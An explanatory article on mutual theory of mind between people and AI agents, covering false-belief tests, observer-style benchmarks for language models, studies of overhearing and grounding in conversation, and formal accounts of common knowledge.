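# Mutual theory of mind between people and AI agents: common ground, communication and the limits of observer tests

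## What is mutual theory of mind, and how does it differ from reading another's mind?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others, and to use those attributions to predict what they will do or decide how to act. People rely on it to follow a conversation, keep a secret or play hide and seek. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1970s, first in chimpanzees and then mostly in children. More recently, computer scientists have given the children's tests to AI systems.

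In mutual theory of mind, each party models the other, and both models change as they interact. Two people assembling a wardrobe together usually do this, but someone watching them through the window does not, even if the observer is good at guessing what they will do next.

The older term, "theory of mind", comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978). They called the ability a "theory" because nobody can observe a mental state directly, only infer it, and because the inferences yield predictions about behaviour.

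### Sally, Anne and the marble

The best-known test of theory of mind is a short play with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. In *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) put this question to autistic children and, for comparison, to typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome. They proposed that autistic children lack a theory of mind, a view that other researchers later challenged.

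The right answer is the basket. Leslie (2000) points out that reaching it takes two attributions, that Sally wants the marble and that she believes it is in the basket. The belief has to be false for the test to work. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly by reporting where the marble is, without thinking about what Sally wants or believes.

The order of theory of mind is the number of mental states nested inside one another. "The marble is in the box" is zero-order, a plain fact about the world. "Sally believes that the marble is in the basket" is first-order. Second-order tests usually add an event to the story, described by Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017) in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*. Sally passes a window and sees Anne move the marble, but Anne doesn't notice her. Anne therefore expects Sally to look in the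 basket, because she wrongly thinks that Sally believes the marble is still there. Children begin to pass spoken first-order tests at around four, and second-order tests one to three years after that.

In the two-place version of the test, a child who gets the second-order question wrong will say "the box", but the answer doesn't show which mistake the child made. The child may have reported where the marble is, or may have correctly worked out what Sally believes without considering what Anne believes about that. Arslan and colleagues used a version in which a third person later moves the object to a third place, so that the two mistakes lead to different answers. They tested 72 children aged five and six. Only 17% of the answers were right, but 65% of the wrong ones were first-order (what one person believes) and 29% were zero-order (where the object is). Most of the children who failed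 were therefore thinking about one person's belief, but not about what someone else believed about it.

In principle the nesting has no end (Anne thinks that Sally thinks that Anne thinks, and so on), but people are bad at it beyond the first few steps and often don't try. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) reviews evidence that people rely on habit and routine in most encounters, and start to reason about the other person when something goes wrong. In the paper's example, one person opens a door for a colleague after working out what the colleague wants, another does it out of habit, and an observer can't tell the difference. Every test that looks only at a machine's behaviour has the same problem.

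### Three ways to share a kitchen

The machines discussed here are mostly large language models, neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to produce more of it, one small piece at a time. A vision-language model also takes in images. Either can serve as the core of an AI agent, which acts, observes the effect and adjusts. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary computer code that calls the model repeatedly, gives it information about what has happened and carries out the actions it outputs.

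There are several ways to test a language model's theory of mind. The obvious one, since the model reads text, is to have it read a story like Sally's and answer questions. In *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022) observed that earlier work on machines had mostly used two arrangements, the passive observer and the fixed role. They proposed a third, in which every agent takes full part. An example shows how the three differ. Sally and Anne share a flat and are making soup. Anne salts it while Sally is out buying bread.

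In the first arrangement, a third party gets this story and has to say whether Sally will add salt when she comes back. She probably will, because she believes that nobody has. The third party can answer correctly without stopping Sally from ruining the soup. A passive observer answers questions about other agents but doesn't act among them, and they don't have to take the observer into account. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and Song, 2018) describes an early machine example, ToMnet, a neural network that learned to predict simple agents in small grid worlds purely from watching them behave. It passed a version of the Sally-Anne test.

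Now suppose Anne is at work and guides Sally through the recipe by phone. This is a fixed-role task, in which Anne always gives the instructions and Sally always follows them. It is harder for Anne than watching would be, because her instructions go wrong if she loses track of what Sally can see or has already done. But because the roles are fixed, Sally never has to decide whether something is worth mentioning, and Anne never has to wonder what Sally is keeping to herself.

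In the third arrangement, Anne and Sally both go in and out of the kitchen, and both can salt the soup, taste it and talk. After Anne salts the soup, she has to decide whether to tell Sally, which depends on whether she thinks Sally saw. Sally comes back with the bread, and Anne says nothing. If Anne usually mentions such things and knows that Sally was out, Sally can probably take the silence to mean that the soup still needs salt. If Anne wrongly thinks that Sally was watching from the hall, Sally can't infer anything from the silence. So to decide whether to add salt, Sally has to consider what Anne thinks Sally knows.

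Suppose they get it wrong and eat the soup anyway. The next evening, Anne calls out "I've salted it" as Sally comes in, and Sally now tastes first. Each has changed her picture of the other and acts on the new one, and this two-way change is what makes theory of mind mutual. Anne's opinion of Sally changes what Anne does, which changes what Sally expects of Anne, so Anne's old opinion may then be out of date. An observer doesn't have this problem, because the observer's opinion of Sally has no effect on her.

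*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) makes the stronger claim that all linguistic communication depends on higher-order theory of mind. It follows the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a speaker means something by an utterance partly by intending the audience to recognise what the speaker intends. Everyday conversation may require less, since people do so much by habit. But higher-order theory of mind is hard to do without when a remark or a silence can be taken in two ways.

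### Symmetric and mutual

Symmetry is a property of the setting, whereas mutuality depends on what the parties do, and the difference matters a good deal when one of them is a machine. Sclar and colleagues call a setting symmetric when all agents have the same abilities, meaning that any of them would have the same options if placed in the same position with the same knowledge, and when the task cannot be done well without theory of mind. They add formal conditions, among them that no agent sees everything. A researcher can check for symmetry by reading the rules of the task, but checking for mutuality requires following the parties over time to see whether each one's picture of the other changes and whether their behaviour changes with it.

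Equal agents need not model one another. *Theory of Scene* (2026) considers agents that all run the same decision policy, differ only in a publicly known role, and choose their actions at the same moment without exchanging messages. In the paper's account of theory of mind, each agent predicts the others' next actions, chooses its best response, and corrects its beliefs about them whenever a prediction fails. The paper contrasts this procedure with its own method for coordinating the same agents.

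The reverse case is more familiar. A parent and a small child model each other all day and are equals in hardly anything. A person and an AI system can be in the same position, and the phrase "mutual theory of mind" entered the study of chatbots with such unequal pairs in view. Wang, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Interaction*, proposed it as a guide for designing conversational agents. Their own case was Jill Watson, a program that answered students' questions on an online class forum. Wang and Goel (2022), in *Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication*, then described the process as a loop:

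1. The AI interprets what the user wants and answers accordingly.
2. The user gathers from the answer how the AI has understood the request, and what the AI seems able to do.
3. The user corrects or follows up, and the AI revises its interpretation and, ideally, shows that it has.

In this loop, each party tracks things like "my understanding of your understanding of my mind", which is second-order theory of mind. *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (2024) lists what the mutual version adds to a one-way model of someone's knowledge and skills. The person has some idea of what the AI knows about them, the AI represents the person's picture of the AI, and both can update through interaction. The paper works with design fictions, which are invented scenes of future products, so its list describes what such a system would need and doesn't show that anyone has built one.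 The empirical work on Jill Watson covered only the first stage of the loop, testing whether the wording of students' posts could reveal what they thought of the program.

The two parties in the loop don't have to be equals. A person and an AI, for example, differ in memory. Van Duijn and colleagues describe language models as "memory-less functions". When a model seems to recall something from last week, the harness has stored it and put it back into the model's input. The AI may therefore have last month's conversation word for word or not have it at all, and the user may not know which.

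Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, built this imbalance into simulated chats in which language models played both user and assistant. In half of the assistant conditions, the assistant received five facts about the user, such as that Jordan works in payroll for a hospital in Columbus, with a note that the facts came from earlier sessions. Nobody told the simulated user that the assistant had this information.

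In such a chat, Jordan and the assistant both know where Jordan works, but this isn't part of their common ground because Jordan doesn't know that the assistant knows. Common ground is the information that the parties to a conversation believe they share, and they build it by giving and seeking evidence that they have understood each other.

People and AI agents also differ in what they can perceive of each other. Wang and colleagues noted that a text-based agent can convey what it can do only through its words. *What should I say?* (2024) lists tone of voice, posture and facial expression as cues the person lacks. The same paper suggests that it may be easier for an AI to form a theory of a human mind than for a human to form one of an AI's. That seems plausible, because models learn from an enormous written record of people explaining themselves and one another, and users have nothing comparable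 to learn from. Vision-language models have since expanded what the AI can perceive, but they do little to help the person read the AI.

People may also be using the wrong method to understand AI agents. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) summarises simulation theory, a long-standing account of theory of mind, as asking what one would do in the other's position. This works to the extent that the two minds are alike. A person who uses it on a system that perceives and remembers quite differently will probably be confident in some wrong conclusions.

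Sending a message also takes effort. A language model can write one in seconds, but a person who is cooking has to stop to do it. In Zhang, Wang and Zhang (2024), people shared a simulated kitchen with an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken, and they found messaging a burden. An agent that interprets a person's silence as Sally interpreted Anne's may therefore misread someone who was just busy.

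### Judging a partner that has no partner

Most measurements of theory of mind in AI come from tests in which the model answers questions about a situation it isn't part of. The model has no partner in these tests, so it is unclear what they show about how it would act as one.

*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) argues that researchers should stop asking whether an AI understands false beliefs and instead study how it changes people's behaviour when they work with it on a real project. It also argues that good collaboration doesn't require the AI to have a theory of mind, only a system that supports adaptation by both the person and the AI.

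The first half of this is persuasive, since people want the partner for the work. But the result of joint work doesn't show who adapted to whom. Wang and colleagues described a one-sided burden on users of earlier chatbots, who had to revise their understanding of the program by trial and error until it gave them what they wanted. A patient enough user could therefore get a respectable score for the pair even if the program didn't model the user at all.

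A false-belief test does isolate the model, so it can show whether the model works out what Sally believes when it is given the facts and asked. In the kitchen, nobody asks Anne what Sally believes. She has to notice that Sally may not know about the salt, decide whether it is worth mentioning, and find out afterwards whether Sally understood. A model could be excellent at answering the test question and poor at these other tasks, and its score would be the same as if it were good at all of them.

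## Why do most tests make the model an observer, and what do they leave out?

Psychologists who test young children usually have them watch a scene, such as the Sally-Anne play, and then answer a question about it. *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 23 classic measures of theory of mind, 17 of which used only this format. Computer scientists kept the format when they borrowed the measures. *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (Ma, Sansom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 21 benchmarks, or standard sets of test items for comparing models. Only three had the model perceive a scene, communicate and act among other agents.

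ToMnet, the 2018 network that learned to predict agents in grid worlds, was an observer of this kind. Rabinowitz and colleagues built it in three parts. The first summarised how an agent had behaved in earlier episodes, which gives clues to what the agent prefers and how far it can see. The second summarised what the agent had done so far in the current episode, and the third used both summaries to predict what the agent would do next.

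In the Sally-Anne version, the agent had to reach another target before going to its goal, a blue object. It could see only the five-by-five patch of the grid around it. When it reached the first target, the objects sometimes swapped places. An agent that missed the swap headed for the spot where the blue object had been, while one that saw it usually didn't. ToMnet saw the whole grid, including swaps the agent missed, and still predicted that the agent would head for the old spot. It did so even when its training had included no swaps, so it must have learned from ordinary behaviour that agents act on what they have seen. It was less accurate about where an agent's vision ended, and predicted that some distant swaps would change the agent's behaviour when they didn't.

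ToMnet observed the whole grid and never had to act on its predictions. Rabinowitz and colleagues left it to future work to limit what the observer can see and to put ToMnet inside an agent that has to act among others.

Other researchers were meanwhile turning the doll play into written stories. By 2019 they had a set of more than 1,000, with questions about where things were, where they had been and where the characters believed they were. Large language models could take these tests with no special training. Michal Kosinski gave 11 models two kinds of false-belief story, and the best, GPT-4, solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds do. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe what followed as a game of "Whac-a-Model", in which each new model is given a new test and the results never converge.

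### What the observer design is good for

Researchers use observer tests partly for practical reasons. The writer of the story decides what Sally saw, so the question has a fixed right answer and nobody has to judge the reply. Every model gets the same items, whereas a conversation with a partner goes differently each time. People can answer the same questions, so a human score for comparison is easy to get. A researcher can put thousands of questions to a new model in an afternoon, without recruiting anyone to talk to it.

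There is also a scientific reason to make the model an observer. Most tasks have auxiliary demands, which are abilities a test-taker needs besides the one the researcher wants to measure. A model cooking with a partner, for example, has to plan, remember a long exchange, phrase messages and work out where the pans are. If it fails, the cause may be any of these rather than a weak theory of mind. Hu and colleagues argue that a scientific test should isolate one ability and include control conditions for whatever else it demands. Their argument supports the observer's role, though they don't set out to defend it. They point to studies in which simpler tasks revealed some theory of mind in children who would fail the usual ones.

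A test of belief reasoning can easily depend on other abilities too, as a story about a bag of popcorn shows. The bag is labelled "chocolate", Sam can't see inside, and the model has to say what Sam believes is in it. GPT-3.5 and several other models got this right. When researchers made the bag transparent, the same models still answered "chocolate". This could be because they had never understood Sam's beliefs, as it first seemed, or because they failed to connect "transparent" with seeing. When people were later tested, they also did worse on the altered stories, though not as badly as the models.

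So a short story with one question is a reasonable way to test whether a model can work out a belief, but many existing stories don't isolate that ability. In an example from Hu and colleagues, someone moves a fork from the kitchen to the bedroom while its owner is away. A model can correctly answer that the owner will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually in kitchens. Wording can also mislead. One test item describes a hard drive's wrong label with the words "yet, confusingly", which leads the reader to expect a confused character. The correct answer is that she isn't confused, because her boss has told her what is on the drive.

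Companies can also train a model on the items it failed. Hu and colleagues compare this to a program that stores the answer to every multiplication it gets wrong, so its score keeps rising but it never learns to multiply. They conclude that researchers should focus less on whether a model's answers match people's and more on whether it reaches them by a similar computation. That would be useful to know, but it is very different from what a user needs to know. Hu and colleagues accept that a test for a product that could harm someone may have to include the full complexity of real use.

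### What an observer never has to do

The format of an observer test leaves out a good deal, even when the test is pure. Suppose Sam, still holding the opaque bag, is on the phone with the model, discussing what to bring to a party.

The test question cues the model to consider Sam's belief, but there is no such cue on the phone or in the case of Anne and the salt. Hu and colleagues note that language models often need a cue before they reason about beliefs, whereas people do it so readily that they see intentions in moving triangles.

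The story also contains every fact needed to answer the question. A model on the phone may lack information about whether Sam has looked inside the bag, and it has to recognize this and ask. The test gives it no practice at doing so, and a multiple-choice format gives no credit for asking a question.

An observer test ends when the model answers, so it leaves out repair, in which one partner in a conversation notices a misunderstanding and corrects it. Repair can make a wrong guess harmless. For example, Sam might say "the red one" and the model might think of the wrong bag. Her next remark then makes no sense to the model until they sort out which bag she meant. A model that guesses badly but repairs well may be a better partner than one that guesses well and never checks, but an observer test would rank it lower.

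Finally, unlike a character in a story, Sam forms beliefs about what the model knows. If she thinks the model has seen a photograph of the bag, she may take its reply "sounds good" as confirmation that there is chocolate inside.

Repair is central to the 2025 critique by Wang, Zhou and colleagues. Wang's earlier work on chatbots introduced the loop of interpreting, answering and correcting. The critique asks whether a model should be scored on one correct inference or on how it improves its understanding with feedback, and suggests counting the turns it needs to understand correctly as one measure. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also object that in most benchmarks people only write the questions or supply the human score, and never appear as users. Users may not want an assistant to have every social skill they value in a person. Someone using a navigation system mostly wants the route, and an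 assistant that guesses a user's intentions too accurately can feel intrusive.

These proposals lose much of the observer test's convenience. The number of turns depends on how clearly the user explains things, and users' preferences don't measure what the model understands. Wang, Zhou and colleagues would keep the older tests and drop only the broad claims that people base on them, so their disagreement with Hu and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Researchers can test how well a model works out beliefs separately, and add the rest later, if it does this equally well from inside and outside a conversation. But if taking part changes how well the model understands, an observer's score may be misleading even about understanding.

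### Hearing every word

Michael Schober and Herbert Clark tested this on people in 1989. They used a reference game, in which a director describes picture cards so that a matcher, who has the same pictures, can pick out the right ones. The two can talk freely and repeat the task with the same cards over several rounds. Schober and Clark added overhearers, who listened to the whole conversation and tried to match the cards themselves but couldn't speak.

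*LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the matchers were almost perfect, while the overhearers matched about 80% of the cards in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. Other overhearers, who started listening only at the third round, matched just 68–73%, even when they could stop and restart the recording.

Overhearers who listened from the beginning heard everything the matchers heard, so missing words can't explain why they did worse. The likely explanation is that the director and the matcher kept talking back and forth until the matcher understood, a process called grounding. If "the one like a dancer" was enough for the matcher, they moved on, and an overhearer who saw no dancer was stuck. An overhearer who understood early had to wait, and one who understood late fell behind. The matcher could also ask questions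 such as "which way is she facing?", which the overhearer couldn't do.

Over repeated rounds, pairs settle on short names for things. The latecomers had missed the early descriptions, so they also had little chance of knowing what the names referred to. Rewinding the recording couldn't help with this, because their part of it didn't include those descriptions.

Wang, Li and colleagues gave the overhearer's task to vision-language models. They used unpublished recordings from 2001, so the models couldn't have seen them in training. In the recordings, ten pairs of students matched photographs of dogs for four rounds and photographs of baskets for another four, 80 conversations in all. Each round had ten target photographs, and the matcher had three extra ones. Every pair matched all the targets correctly in every round, and by the second round they needed about half as many words as in the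 first.

Seven models read the transcripts, looked at the 13 numbered pictures and tried to list the ten targets in order. The larger commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded) averaged between 46% and 77%, depending on the round and the pictures. The models with publicly available weights never averaged more than 43%. People who overhear get better from round to round, but none of the models improved consistently. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-32B didn't improve even when the researchers told them the right answers after each round.

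The experiment can't show that the models did badly because they were overhearers. Schober and Clark compared matchers with overhearers, but here the models were only overhearers. No model played the matcher with the same pictures, and no human overhearers heard these recordings. One of the follow-up tests also suggests that at least some of the trouble was in keeping track of ten objects through a long, untidy text. When Qwen got the description of one object at a time instead of the whole transcript, its first-round accuracy rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and GPT-4o's rose by 16 for the dogs.

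Models did much better in a second experiment. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) used conversations about 12 abstract shapes and gave four open models one description at a time to match to a shape. Without any history, the models were barely better than chance (about 8%). When they also saw the group's earlier descriptions and the right answer to each, they reached about 80%. With a different group's history they reached only 30–50%, so they were learning the first group's names for the shapes and not just how the game works.

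One likely reason the right answers helped here and not with the dogs and baskets is that Tan and colleagues kept the shapes in the same places, under the same letters, throughout. If "the dancer" had been C before, a model could answer C again without using the picture. Wang, Li and colleagues reshuffled the photographs every round, so the old numbers were useless. In line with this explanation, Tan and colleagues found that accuracy was low when they removed the earlier descriptions of the shape in question. People who read the same conversations did far better than the models on the first items, although they learned only whether each answer was right or wrong.

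### Real conversations, with the model outside

Researchers who find invented stories too artificial have turned to recordings of people talking. These have no narrator to lay events out neatly, but the model still reads a transcript afterwards and can't join in.

*Views Are My Own, but Also Yours* (Soubki, Murzaku and colleagues, 2024) presents an early example, Common-ToM, which consists of 7,374 yes-or-no questions about four telephone calls. In one call, A asks B, "And now are you not smoking?" and B replies that she is. The question might be whether A believes that B has stopped, or whether B believes that A believes it, and some questions add a third level of belief. Each question comes with a few lines of the call before and after the point it is about.

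GPT-4 answered 63.4% of the questions correctly, while guessing would have given about 50%. Two graduate students got 80% on a sample of 60 questions, with 85% on first-order questions and 75% on third-order ones. A small system that recorded what each speaker believed and then applied fixed rules to this record reached 71%. This system had an advantage because the answer key was made by applying the same rules to human labels of the speakers' beliefs. Some of the students' "errors" may therefore be disagreements with the rules.

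FANToM (Kim et al., 2023) tests models on conversations written by a language model. Someone leaves, the others discuss something, and the person returns, which also makes real group conversations hard to follow. The questions cover what this person believes about the topic, who could answer a question about it, and who has had access to the information. On the strictest score, which requires correct answers to every theory-of-mind question about a piece of information, GPT-4 got 12.3% in 2023 and graduate students got 87.5%.

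In a 2026 rerun on 174 of the original 870 sets of questions, GPT-5.5 reached 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The original test graded answers by automatic text matching and the rerun used a language model, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the change in grading probably doesn't explain such a large rise. The newer models did better when choosing between two options than when listing everyone who knew something. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, said a man knew about a trip to Ecuador that the others had discussed before he arrived. GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and left people off the list unless they had said outright that they knew.

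Some of the remaining errors come from flaws in the test. In one conversation, Collin describes a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in, says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition. The model answered that he believes she does know, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. That answer is at least as sensible. In a live conversation, a participant could settle the question by asking Collin who he thinks Nina is.

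In both tests the model reads every word that matters. The task is harder when people are doing something physical, because much of what they know is never said. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2026) used six recordings of a building search in which a director with a partly wrong map guided a searcher by voice. Three models (o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and a small version of Gemma) and human annotators had only the dialogue. After each of 1,142 utterances, they wrote down what each person now believed, wanted and had committed to. Annotators who could watch the searcher's head-camera video provided the reference answers.

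Against this reference, o3-mini and Gemma had about 1,250 discrepancies each, the human annotators about 1,600 and Claude about 3,400. These totals are almost useless for comparing the models and people, because each model judged its own notes and Claude judged the people's. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the judging on one dialogue and found that about 88% of the discrepancies o3-mini reported in its own notes were real, compared with about 73% of those Claude reported in its own notes and 52% of those it reported in the human notes.

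One difference that does look meaningful is that the human annotators wrote down about 230 beliefs that the reference didn't support, while the models wrote down roughly 450 to 1,500. Claude judged both its own notes and the people's and found over six times as many unsupported beliefs in its own, so a lenient judge can't explain the difference. The models tended to fill gaps with something plausible. A director who isn't sure which room the searcher is in can ask, but no annotator here could, so a careful one had to leave the entry blank.

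The hardest of these tests for an outsider is a Lego puzzle in *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (Zhu, Bradford and colleagues, 2026). Three directors each see a different side of the same structure, and a builder who sees none of them has to put it together from their instructions, so no one can do it alone. Nine of the ten groups in the main data succeeded, in about seven minutes on average. Human annotators recorded the speech, gestures and block movements, and the models had to work out from these records what the group had built. The score below covers the nine successful groups and measures the overlap between a model's list of block positions and the real one, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

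| What the model received | When scored | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | GPT-5 mini / GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block movements only | After each turn | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Block movements only | Whole dialogue | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Speech, gestures and movements | After each turn | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Speech, gestures and movements | Whole dialogue | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Giving the models what people said made them worse at following each step but better at getting the final result. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra information is mostly noise until there is enough of it. They used GPT-5 only where GPT-5 mini left out part of its answer, and they have no good explanation for why a much smaller model outperformed the pair. The form of the answer also differed between the two conditions, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable.

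The models also had to list the group's common ground, which couldn't be checked against a physical structure. Zhu and colleagues instead compared the models' lists with the output of a program that assumes people believe what they see, what they act on and what they say. The overlap was low, between 0.14 and 0.36 over whole dialogues. But the program's conclusions about the blocks had an overlap of only 0.37 with what the groups built, so a model whose list differed from the program's wasn't necessarily wrong.

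Qwen and GPT-5 agreed perfectly with the program on one group, the tenth, which talked for almost an hour and never solved the puzzle. Its members were so confused about the task that they had hardly any common ground, so the models were correct to list little or nothing.

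## What does building common ground require?

Talking isn't enough to create common ground, and neither is knowing the same things. The tenth group in the Lego study talked for almost an hour and still had hardly any. In the simulated chats, the assistant knew where Jordan worked, but Jordan didn't know that it knew. Closing a gap like this opens another one a level higher. If Jordan finds out, the assistant may not realise that Jordan has found out, and if it does realise, Jordan may not know that.

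### Why one more message never settles it

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis coined the term "common knowledge" for what people have when no such gap is left. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define it for any group of people or computers. Let E p mean that everyone in the group knows p. Then E²p means that everyone knows that E p, E³p means that everyone knows that E²p, and so on. Common knowledge of p, or C p, requires the whole series:

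C p = E p and E²p and E³p and so on, without end

A single level can make a practical difference. Halpern and Moses use an old puzzle in which Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Both know that at least one of them is muddy, so E p holds. But Alice can't rule out that she is clean and Bob sees no mud, so E²p doesn't hold. Their father tells them, "At least one of you has mud on your head," and asks whether either can prove that it is on their own. Both say no. Each then reasons that if they were clean, the other would have seen no mud and said yes. When the father asks again, both say yes. Each already knew what he told them, but hearing it together let them work out the answer, which hearing it in private would not have done.

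Alice and Bob needed two levels of knowledge, but in the coordinated-attack problem no finite number is enough. Two generals are camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They can win only by attacking together, and neither will attack unless certain that the other will too. They communicate by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A sends the message "attack at dawn". If it arrives, B knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B does, so B sends the messenger back with a confirmation. If that arrives, A knows that B knows, but B can't be sure it arrived, so A has to confirm the confirmation. Each message that gets through adds one level of knowledge for the general who receives it, but the general who sent it doesn't know whether it arrived.

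*Common knowledge revisited* gives a short proof that no number of confirmations is enough. Suppose some scheme did work, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which both generals attack. This number is at least one, because neither general would attack without any messages. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The other general must therefore attack even if it doesn't arrive, because otherwise the sender would attack alone. So both generals would attack with one fewer message delivered, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest. Halpern and Moses proved more generally that the generals can safely attack only when the attack is common knowledge, and that unreliable messages can't create common knowledge.

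Guaranteed delivery doesn't solve the problem if the delivery time is uncertain. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, describe a message that always arrives, after either one second or two. Two seconds after sending it, the sender knows that the other person has it. But the receiver may have only just got it, and so can't rule out that it was sent one second ago, in which case the sender couldn't yet be sure it had arrived. Each further level of knowing what the other knows takes another second, so they never reach all the levels. On the standard definition, nothing that people say in a video meeting becomes common knowledge, because internet delays vary.

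Gonczarowski and Moses take this as a reason to change the definition of common knowledge, which requires everyone to gain the knowledge at the same instant. In their version, the sender knows when she sends the message that the receiver will know, when he receives it, that she knew when she sent it, and so on. The contents of a note carried by a pigeon that never gets lost can then be common knowledge, even if the flight takes somewhere between seven and eight hours. This version fits ordinary talk much better, but it doesn't help the generals, because their messages may never arrive.

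People can arrange to meet even when some of their messages go missing. In an example from Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Don and Michael arrange by email to meet at a restaurant. If the connection is unreliable, they may send a few more emails, or Don may telephone. They stop when they believe they understand each other well enough for the purpose. Unlike the generals, they can accept a small risk.

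### Evidence that covers every level at once

Psychologists found the same regress in ordinary phrases such as "the movie". In *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, Clark and Marshall (1981) imagine that an early newspaper lists *A Day at the Races* at the Roxy that night, and Ann and Bob talk about it. Bob then sees in the late edition that the movie is *Monkey Business*, and circles the correction in red. Ann later sees the correction and his circle, but Bob doesn't know that she has. If she asks him whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy that night, she means *Monkey Business* and knows that he knows it is showing. But he will probably think she means *A Day at the Races*, because he believes she hasn't heard about the change. Clark and Marshall then add a blue pencil mark and a mirror to create cases where the misunderstanding arises at higher and higher levels of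 knowledge about each other's knowledge.

Ann therefore seems to have an endless list of things to check before using a phrase that takes her a second to say. She could check only the first few levels, since the rest will nearly always hold if those do, but even that is a lot of work. Four levels comprise 30 separate statements for two people and over 11,000 for a group of ten, according to the entry on common ground in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science. Clark and Marshall suggest that people easily lose track of anything beyond the fourth level.

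They also cite a study in which at most half of the twelve-year-olds could describe cartoons of people thinking about each other's thoughts, although much younger children often use phrases like "the movie" correctly. This argument now looks weaker because many children pass second-order false-belief tests well before age twelve.

Clark and Marshall's better argument is about evidence. If Ann and Bob had read the correction together, that one event would have justified every level, and Ann would have had no reason to check them one by one. Adapting an idea of Lewis's, they say that a situation gives two people mutual knowledge of p (their term for common knowledge) when:

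1. both have reason to believe that the situation holds;
2. it indicates to both that each of them has reason to believe this;
3. it indicates to both that p.

A candle on the table between Ann and Bob meets all three conditions if they can see each other looking at it. They could then work out any level of "she knows that he knows" if they had to, so they don't need to store the levels separately. When the evidence is weaker, Ann has to assume more, as Clark and Marshall's cases in the table show.

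| What the mutual knowledge rests on | Example | What Ann has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of a community | She mentions Freud's theory of neurosis to a fellow psychiatrist | They mutually know that both are psychiatrists, and all psychiatrists know the theory |
| Being physically present together | "This candle", with the candle in front of them | Bob is paying attention at the same time and is rational |
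| An earlier mention | "I bought a candle", then "the candle" | The same, and Bob understood the first mention and remembers it |
| A link to something present or mentioned | "I bought a candle, but the wick had broken off" | The same, and people in their community know that candles have wicks |

These assumptions are harder to make with a chatbot. The OECS entry points out that a chatbot has no profession or home town, so a nuclear physicist won't know whether to talk to it about leptons as they would to a colleague. Current models can discuss leptons well, but it is harder to work out what they don't know. A person's job and background suggest where their knowledge ends, and a model has neither. Having mentioned something earlier is also less reliable evidence that the chatbot knows it, since the harness may not have kept last week's conversation.

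The philosopher Robert Stalnaker used common ground to explain what speakers take for granted. If Ann says that the wick has broken off, she presupposes that there is a candle. Clark and Marshall report that Stalnaker at first defined presupposition with only a few levels of belief about the listener. In 1978 he replaced this with common ground, meaning whatever the speaker treats as the participants' common knowledge. Each new utterance updates it. Common ground in this sense is the speaker's own view of what the participants share, so it can be wrong, and two people can leave a conversation with different ideas of what they agreed.

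### How two people ground a remark

Stalnaker's account describes idealised speakers who make no slips and listeners who understand correctly. Real listeners mishear things, so speakers need some way of finding out whether a remark has become common ground. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, explain how they do it, using a recorded conversation. Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". Alan had spoken all the words of his question in his first turn, but he hadn't succeeded in asking it until Barbara had checked the end of it. The process goes like this:

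1. Alan presents an utterance for Barbara to consider.
2. Barbara gives evidence of how far she has got. She may not have noticed that he spoke, or she may have noticed without hearing the words, heard them without understanding, or understood.
3. If there is a problem, one of them repairs it. Barbara's "have a car?" shows Alan exactly which part he needs to confirm.
4. Barbara accepts the utterance, here by starting to answer it, and Alan takes her answer as evidence that she understood.

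Silence can be weak evidence of understanding, because a listener who has misunderstood may not realise it. Clark and Brennan argue that people therefore look for positive evidence, which commonly takes three forms. A listener can acknowledge what the speaker said with "uh huh" or a nod, make a suitable next move such as answering a question, or keep paying attention.

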